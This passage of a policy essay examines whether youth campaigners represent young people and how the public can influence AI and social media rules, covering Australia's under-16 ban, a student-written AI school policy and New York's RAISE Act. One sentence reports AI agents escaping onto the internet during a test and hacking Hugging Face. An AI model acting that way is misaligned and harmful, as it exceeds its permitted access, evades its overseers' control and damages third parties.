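Teenagers are also divided about AI. In the Survation poll, 60 per cent used generative AI, yet 39 per cent thought the government should ban AI tools for under-16s. Fischer and colleagues interviewed and held discussions with dozens of teenagers, and reported that most thought chatbot bans would not work on their own. Many also said they could easily ignore a notice telling them they were talking to a machine. The Youth AI Privacy Act, which the Young People's Alliance supported, would require such notices every 30 minutes. The Act contains other protections, so the Alliance may have backed it despite that clause.

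### Australia's ban

Adults led the campaign for the Australian law. In 2024 Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, asked a former chief justice to work out how a state social media ban could operate. Malinauskas's wife had read *The Anxious Generation*, a book by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt about phones and teenagers' mental health. News Corp's newspapers ran a campaign called Let Them Be Kids. A radio presenter, Michael Wipfli, co-founded another, 36 Months, whose petition to raise the minimum age for social media from 13 to 16 gathered more than 100,000 signatures. The federal opposition leader, Peter Dutton, promised a ban in June, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised a law in September.

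Public consultation on the bill itself lasted about a day. The government introduced it on 21 November 2024, and a Senate committee closed submissions the next day, held a single hearing on 25 November and reported on the 26th. The committee received about 15,000 submissions, many of them after Elon Musk criticised the bill on X. The House of Representatives passed it by 102 votes to 13 and the Senate by 34 to 19, and its passage was complete by 29 November. A different committee had studied social media for about six months, and its final report, published that month, did not recommend an age limit.

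In October, more than 140 academics and organisations signed an open letter that called a social media ban "too blunt an instrument". ReachOut, an online mental health service for young people, warned that teenagers would get round a ban and then hide any trouble from their parents for fear of punishment. UNICEF Australia also opposed it. Leo Puglisi, a 17-year-old who had founded an online news channel at 11, said the politicians had not grown up with social media and did not understand how much of daily life happened there. Submissions were open for only one day, which gave teenagers without an organisation little chance to make one.

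Most of the organisations that objected were adult-run, and no vote of teenagers had authorised them either. But they seem to have shared the opinion of most children the law covered. In 2025 about 17,000 children answered an online questionnaire from *Behind the News*, the public broadcaster's news programme for schools, and about 70 per cent thought the ban was a bad idea. Any child could answer, so the figure is less reliable than one from a weighted poll. But in a YouGov poll from the week of the debate, 77 per cent of adults supported the ban, and the politicians depended on adults' votes.

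If the objectors influenced the law, they influenced only its details. It exempted messaging apps, online games, and health and education services, and gave companies a year to prepare. Those exemptions would also have pleased parents, so they are weak evidence that the objectors won anything.

Two 15-year-olds, Noah Jones and Macy Neyland, challenged the law in the High Court, Australia's highest court, in November 2025. They too had adult backing, from the Digital Freedom Project, a group led by a Libertarian politician from New South Wales. Australia's constitution has no general right to free speech, but the court has found that it implies a freedom of political communication. A law that burdens that freedom must pursue a legitimate purpose in a proportionate way. Neyland argued that young people are "the voters of tomorrow" and that the government should not silence them.

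Reddit brought its own challenge, and the judges were hearing arguments in early November 2026, according to ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026). The barrister Stephen Lloyd told them that the law burdens teenagers only modestly, as Reed (2026) reported in *Stephen Lloyd SC says Social Media ban burdens teens modestly*. A heavier burden would need a better justification. Going to court also spared Jones and Neyland the question of whom they represented, because plaintiffs only have to show that a law affects their own rights, while campaigners have to tell legislators why anyone should listen to them.

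### What happened after the ban

The ban took effect on 10 December 2025. Platforms such as TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube must take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts, and can be fined up to A$49.5 million if they don't. Children and parents face no penalty. By mid-January the companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts.

However, months later seven in ten under-16s still had an account, according to figures from the government's eSafety Commissioner cited in *To protect kids online, don't ban them from social media. Regulate design* (Iorio, 2026). Both numbers can be right. Australia has far fewer than 4.7 million children between 8 and 15, so many of the closed accounts must have been duplicates or unused, and a child who loses an account can open another. The objectors had predicted this evasion. Their other warning, that teenagers would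 stop telling adults when something went wrong, is harder to check.

Iorio works for EPIC, a privacy group that prefers design rules to bans, and argues that children who get round a ban will find the same harmful product. Legislators would need design rules to protect these children anyway, so it is unclear what a ban adds. The American students' answers about TikTok suggest that a ban can help by freeing teenagers from having to be online because their friends are, but that benefit shrinks when most of their friends still have accounts.

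Other governments have followed Australia despite the evasion there. Besides Britain's plan, Denmark and Malaysia announced age limits in November 2025, and California's governor signed a functional ban for under-16s in 2026. France passed a ban for under-15s that was due to start in January 2027, but its top court struck it down (Collings, 2026, *French Top Court Gets It Right, Strikes Down Social Media Ban*). British teenagers also expect evasion. In the Survation poll, 81 per cent thought most people their age would try to get round a ban, although 65 per cent thought it would reduce the time under-16s spend on their phones.

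### Who authorised them

Few of the campaigners described so far could show that young people had chosen them. The clearest exception is Mara Babb, who spoke for a regional association of student councils at Maryland's design code hearing and brought a resolution. But the pupils had elected their representatives to deal with school matters in general and may have known nothing about the bill. Qureshi could claim to speak for the 200-odd members of Design It For Us, who he said made their endorsements democratically, but not for the millions of American teenagers who had never heard of the group.

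People who join a protest give its organisers some authority to speak for them, but only on the main demand. In New York, three-quarters of the strikers whom Kessler and Pizmony-Levy surveyed did not name any organisation that had contacted them about the strike. They had agreed to march for action on climate change, and a group that later negotiated over a particular tax credit could not say they had agreed to the credit.

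Encode has less formal authority to speak for students than it did when it had student chapters, because its staff of about ten has no student membership to consult. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that it was "almost impossible" for her to say "I am the voice of the people", because people's views on AI are so varied and often only half formed. She also worried about exaggerating support that might not exist. For these reasons, she lets Encode's partner groups make their own case.

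This is more honest than claiming a mandate and avoids attributing to people views they haven't expressed. But Encode still decides which groups to invite, and organised interests were already the best represented in legislatures. People with half-formed views, who are numerous by Revanur's account, have no group to represent them.

### The label "youth"

Campaigners who cannot claim to represent young people may still imply that they do by calling themselves a youth group. Swiss climate strikers had mixed feelings about the word "youth". *Climate Youth to Power* (Schaupp, Petermann and Haab, 2024) analyses 27 interviews, 22 of them with active climate strikers aged between 17 and 30. The interviewers didn't ask about youth, but every activist brought it up. The movement called itself the climate strike, while the public called it *Klimajugend* (climate youth), which became the German-speaking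 Swiss word of the year for 2019.

The strikers thought the label opened doors and protected them from some of the hostility that adult politicians face. It also let people treat them as sweet children who did not need an answer. They lacked votes, expert standing and money or labour to withhold, so they looked for allies among scientists, the feminist movement and trade unions. To avoid being taken over, they tried a rule that other organisations could support them but they would not commit to supporting anyone in return. Most interviewees said the rule had proved unrealistic.

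One striker thought the movement represented Swiss youth "because all young people want to have a future." Young people probably do share that interest, but they can still have different opinions about policy. Two 17-year-olds who both want a stable climate can disagree about whether to ban oil heating, perhaps because one has parents who cannot afford a new boiler.

### Why listen to them anyway

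A group can provide useful evidence without being typical. *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025) describes a workshop in which 17 teenagers searched common AI systems for harmful behaviour and reported their findings through a prototype tool. The researchers judged that the teenagers could carry out insightful audits. A group that small cannot show how often a fault occurs, but a single teenager can show that it exists, and a developer can then test for it. Elliston Berry's evidence was useful for the same reason, because Snapchat did delay, whether or not such delays were typical.

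Testimony is less reliable as a guide to who needs help. In the Youth Endowment Fund survey, children who had committed or suffered serious violence were the most exposed to violent content online. The proportion who had seen it stayed at around nine in ten between 2025 and 2026, while among children not involved in violence it fell from 65 to 56 per cent. Such children seldom join campaigns or testify to committees. The large survey included them, but a legislator who heard only from the young people who came to the capital would not have known that their exposure had not fallen.

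Campaigners' lack of a mandate matters most when a bill forces a choice between things that young people value differently. Berry could tell senators how long a fake nude stayed online, but nobody can say from experience how much privacy all teenagers should give up for age checks. When opinion is as divided as it is on age checks, legislators need both a witness and either a good poll or a deliberative panel whose members study the issue first.

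## What does this mean for public input into frontier AI rules?

Specialists usually make the best technical decisions about frontier AI rules, such as how to test a model for dangerous abilities. The public has most to add on questions of value, such as how much risk is acceptable, who should bear it and who may read a company's safety reports, because specialists have no special authority over these. But when officials and companies have asked ordinary people about AI, the clearest effects have been on companies' own documents, and laws have hardly changed.

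### Technical questions and questions of value

If a law requires companies to assess each new model before release, someone has to choose the tests, decide how hard testers should push the model, and work out what the results mean outside the laboratory. Evidence can settle many disputes about these choices, but letters from the public, however many, cannot show whether a test would detect a model's ability to help someone make a pathogen.

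Suppose the tests lead experts to estimate that releasing the model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 1,000 people. The expected toll is 0.1 deaths a year, the same as a hazard that kills one person every ten years. One person might fear the accident more, because a town may never recover from losing 1,000 people at once. Another might accept the risk for the sake of medicines the model could help discover. Better tests would improve the estimate but wouldn't settle that disagreement.

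California's law on frontier AI already contains a judgement of this kind. The law counts an event as a catastrophe if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. An earlier version of the bill set the casualty threshold at 100, and no experiment could show which threshold is right.

Many decisions require both measurement and a value judgment. For example, software that blocks people who ask a model for help with cyberattacks might, on a strict setting, stop 95 of every 100 attackers but also block 2,000 honest security researchers. A looser setting might stop 80 of every 100 attackers and block 200 researchers. Engineers can measure those numbers, but choosing a setting means deciding whether stopping 15 more attackers is worth blocking 1,800 more researchers.

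Deciding who may see safety reports also takes both expert and political judgment. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that developers may black out parts of their published reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if they justify it and keep records. They send summaries of their risk assessments to a state office. Security experts can judge which details would help an attacker, but how to weigh a company's trade secrets against the public's interest in knowing about a danger is a political question.

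*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share the confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Its example is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents, most of them running on an unreleased research model, got onto the internet during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sharing reports would help officials in other states but would not by itself inform the public.

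### Where more voices help

Ordinary users can find faults that specialists miss. In *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, 17 teenagers spent part of a two-hour session trying to "break" an image generator, Google's image search and its search suggestions, drawing on their hobbies, backgrounds and knowledge of trends. This approach works for everyday products, where anyone can recognise a stereotyped picture, but testing whether a model could help design a weapon requires people who know about weapons. The group was also unusual, since the researchers recruited partly through after-school science programmes and 15 of the 17 had some computing experience.

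People also notice who is harmed by a system's mistakes. When Britain cancelled school exams in 2020, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to adjust teachers' predicted grades, partly according to each school's past results. It lowered about 39 per cent of A-level grades, which decide university places. The algorithm kept national results close to those of earlier years, as its designers intended, but a strong pupil at a historically weak school could lose a university place because of earlier pupils' results. Students didn't need to understand the statistics to see that this was unfair. They protested, and the government abandoned the algorithm within days.

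Public input is of little use to officials when thousands of people send the same message, or when people argue about a test without evidence on whether it works. More than 10,000 people and organisations commented on the White House's AI Action Plan, according to a hearing paper from the House Science Committee (2026). An official who spent ten minutes on each comment would need about 42 working weeks to read them all.

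### Ninety-eight students write a school policy

From 17 to 19 July 2026, 98 high school students from all 50 states met in Boston to write a national policy on AI in schools. They worked in a replica of the US Senate chamber at the Edward M. Kennedy Institute, which hosted the event with MIT's RAISE programme, the school superintendents' association AASA, and Day of AI, a non-profit that supplies AI lessons and teacher training. School leaders picked the students, according to NPR's report *Congress hasn't passed AI rules for schools* (Michigan Public, 2026).

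The students had sent in proposals beforehand, which the institute's staff combined into a draft, as Langreo (2026) reports in *Students Created a National AI Policy Framework. Here's What It Includes*. Four subcommittees then debated the rules for students, parents, teachers and administrators.

One argument was about when AI lessons should begin. Lucia Herrera of Missouri objected that the draft let students use AI before they knew how. Her subcommittee proposed teaching AI literacy as soon as a school gives children devices. Others replied that teachers were already stretched and poor schools could not pay, so the students added a request for federal money. They also removed a clause that would have let parents veto their children's use of AI.

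The hardest argument was about students who turn to a school chatbot for emotional support. Several participants wanted privacy for classmates who confided in it about sexuality or a mental health crisis. Dylan Dornack of Iowa answered that the software had to tell a trusted adult if a student was suicidal, even if the student feared being outed. The chamber sided with Dornack, but the text it adopted, Day of AI's *Student Senate STUDENT FIRST Act* (2026), is weaker than the debate suggests. It requires the chatbot to refuse the request and take action, which "may include" alerting school officials.

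Ethan Liu of West Virginia had written a speech against the Students First Act because some amendments contradicted others. The organisers allowed late corrections, and Liu voted for the bill. It passed 82 to 16, according to NPR and AASA's *The Students First Act* (2026), although the organisers' recap from MIT RAISE gives 84 to 14.

The act has 53 provisions. It bans AI in graded tests and for writing, but allows it for editing, brainstorming and studying after eighth grade. High school students may refuse to use AI and get a different assignment. Teachers cannot rely on AI alone to set grades, and they can make a student defend a suspicious essay aloud. Two school officials must examine the work of anyone accused of misusing AI, and the student can appeal. Administrators must consult students, staff and families before writing AI rules, and must review the rules every year.

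Some problems remained after the late corrections. The act forbids students to write with AI, yet requires those who used it "during the drafting phase" to prove that they know the subject. A parent who uses AI to help with graded work without the teacher's permission could get the child suspended or expelled. The funding clause doesn't specify an amount. Professional drafters would probably have caught the first two problems, but the students had one weekend to write the act.

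The act is not law, but AASA planned to send it to more than 10,000 school leaders. By early August, Brandon Boswell, a Florida science teacher who had attended the festival's events for educators, had added oral exams to his class rules and credited the students with the idea. Gyimah Whitaker, the superintendent in Decatur, Georgia, said the act would help her district write its first AI policy, though she doubted that teachers needed a state course every two years.

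The students did well on a question of value they understood from experience, but less well on money and drafting. Frontier AI is further from their daily lives, so a panel on it would need more time, as well as neutral experts to question.

### Panels and consultations on AI

Belgium tried something closer to that in 2024, when it held the presidency of the Council of the European Union. Sixty residents met over three weekends between February and April to discuss AI, and gave the government their recommendations. They were chosen at random, so they had a better claim than the Boston students to resemble the public. But EU negotiators had settled the main terms of the AI Act, the union's law on AI, in December 2023, so the panel came too late to affect it.

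Companies have found it easier to act on public input. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and they cast more than 38,000 votes. About half of the principles overlapped with Anthropic's existing list, and the public's list put more weight on impartiality and accessibility. Anthropic trained a test model on the public's list, and in 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the list for its commercial model Claude 3. In 2025 OpenAI compared the views of about 1,000 people with its own rules for model behaviour and made some of the changes they suggested.

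Both examples are documented changes to a text. But the companies chose the questions, picked which answers to adopt and could reverse the changes later. They also asked how a chatbot should behave, and a company can concede more easily on that than on whether to release a dangerous model.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI came from a much larger consultation. Companies can use the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. The AI Office received about 430 submissions in 2024. Independent experts led the drafting, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. Model developers also had their own workshops with the experts.

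Early drafts of the code, the first of which appeared in November 2024, made companies assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The third draft moved it to a list of risks that companies could consider, and civil society groups objected. The final version, in July 2025, kept assessment compulsory for four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. A large consultation can therefore change a text in a direction that many participants oppose. The AI Office had reason to keep developers content, because the code was voluntary and Meta refused to sign even the final version.

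### Comparing the channels

The AI Action Plan is a poor test of whether comments matter, because the White House asked for them before it had published a draft. OpenAI's comment asked for relief from state AI laws, and the July 2025 plan directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal funding. The plan is in line with OpenAI's request, but without a draft to compare it with, nobody can tell whether the comment made a difference.

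California's privacy agency published draft rules on software that makes important decisions about people. After hundreds of comments and a letter from Governor Gavin Newsom urging caution, it narrowed the rules in 2025 to software that replaces or largely replaces human judgement. Businesses had asked for such changes, while unions and privacy groups wanted broader rules. Comments seem to work best for people who can say exactly which words to change and what the change would save.

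| Channel | Example | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational sponsorship | SB 53, California | Encode and two adult-run groups | Law in 2025, without audits |
| Comment period | White House AI Action Plan | More than 10,000 commenters | Plan published, with no earlier draft to compare |
| Comment period | California rules on automated decisions | Hundreds of commenters | Agency narrowed the rules |
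| Drafting consultation | EU code of practice | Nearly 1,000 participants | Duties changed between drafts |
| Youth advisory council | Nevada Youth Legislature | 21 high school students | May request one bill each regular session |
| Deliberative panel | Belgium's panel on AI | 60 randomly chosen residents | Recommendations came after the EU deal |
| Model legislature | Students First Act | 98 students picked by schools | One teacher changed class rules |
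| Ballot measure | California's Proposition 24, 2020 | All voters, 56 per cent in favour | Created the state's privacy agency |

Nevada's council has the right to put a bill before the legislature, which a company's teen panel does not, though adults still decide whether the bill passes. Groups that sponsor bills have more influence over the wording, but sponsorship requires skilled staff. Only ballot measures let the public make the decision. They suit plain questions better than technical ones because voters cannot amend the text. A rich sponsor can also decide what the text says, as OpenAI's abandoned measure on children and chatbots showed. Panels let people learn before they answer, but their members usually cannot make anyone act on the answer.

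### What is open in December 2026

New York offers the best opportunity for public input. From 1 January 2027 its Department of Financial Services will have broad power to write rules under the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). State agencies must normally publish a proposed rule and take comments for 60 days. The department's new AI office will also report every year on the safety of frontier models and recommend changes to the act, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The office hired its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, only in September. An office that small may welcome a carefully researched comment for the same reason legislators welcome a lobbyist's free labour.

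New York has also begun preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that large developers must register by 1 January. On 17 November, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Outsiders could help by comparing each company's published framework with what the company does and reporting any discrepancies.

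In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change which models and developers the law covers. It must consider the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies, but the statute does not name young people or the general public. A youth group would have to contribute as an expert or persuade legislators to widen the list. Illinois's audits do not start until 2028, so its legislators have the 2027 session to decide whether auditors should judge the risk itself as well as a company's promises.

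The federal bills will lapse in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, which is when the texts are easiest to change. In the letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode and Design It For Us have already told senators that companies' voluntary transparency will fall short without binding federal standards. The new Congress could also separately take up a narrower bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, which would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems.

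The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) is the least open to public input. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed it on 29 September. They agreed to set up internal controls and a team to check them, have an outside auditor assess them, and have an independent board committee oversee the work. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the auditors' findings go to that committee and that the agreement creates no new legal requirements. President Trump called it morally binding.

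The companies have since agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January. But the auditors have no deadline to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Campaigners could reasonably ask each company to publish its auditor's name, the questions it gave the auditor and a summary of the answers. The companies can refuse, but refusing would be harder if a state required the same information.

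### Should young people have a channel of their own?

One argument for special youth input is that young people will live with the results for longer. A 16-year-old can expect about 60 more years of life and a 60-year-old a little over 20, so the teenager would lose nearly three times as many years in a fatal catastrophe. But the teenager also has more to gain if AI leads to new medicines. Longer exposure is a reason to give young people's interests weight, but legislators can't infer from it whether strict or loose rules would serve them better.

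The other, stronger argument is that under-18s cannot vote, so politicians can ignore them with little electoral risk, as Australia's did when they banned under-16s from social media. But this does not apply to campaigners in their twenties, and it applies even more to small children, whom no campaign consults. Parents vote partly with their children in mind, but the Boston students' chatbot debate was about secrets that some of them would keep from their parents.

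The need for speed is an argument against special youth input. The White House announced the companies' deadlines on 3 December, 28 days before the first one, while Belgium's panel took more than two months. A panel is a poor way to respond to an emergency. But it could settle a lasting principle in advance, such as what the public should learn after a serious incident, so that officials don't have to decide this during one.

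A panel's lack of expertise matters less on questions of value, if its members can question specialists who disagree with each other. Capture is a greater danger, because organisers choose the members, the experts and the question. The Students First Act calls for AI lessons and teacher training, both of which Day of AI provides. Nobody has shown that the organisers steered the students, who brought their own proposals and also restricted AI heavily. But choosing an organiser with no stake in the answer would remove the doubt about steering.

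New York's office could try this cheaply. It could choose a panel by lottery, reserve some seats for people under 18, and ask the panel how much of an incident report the public should see. The office could then publish the panel's answer in its annual report and explain why it rejected any of the advice, so the teenagers would know what happened to their suggestions.
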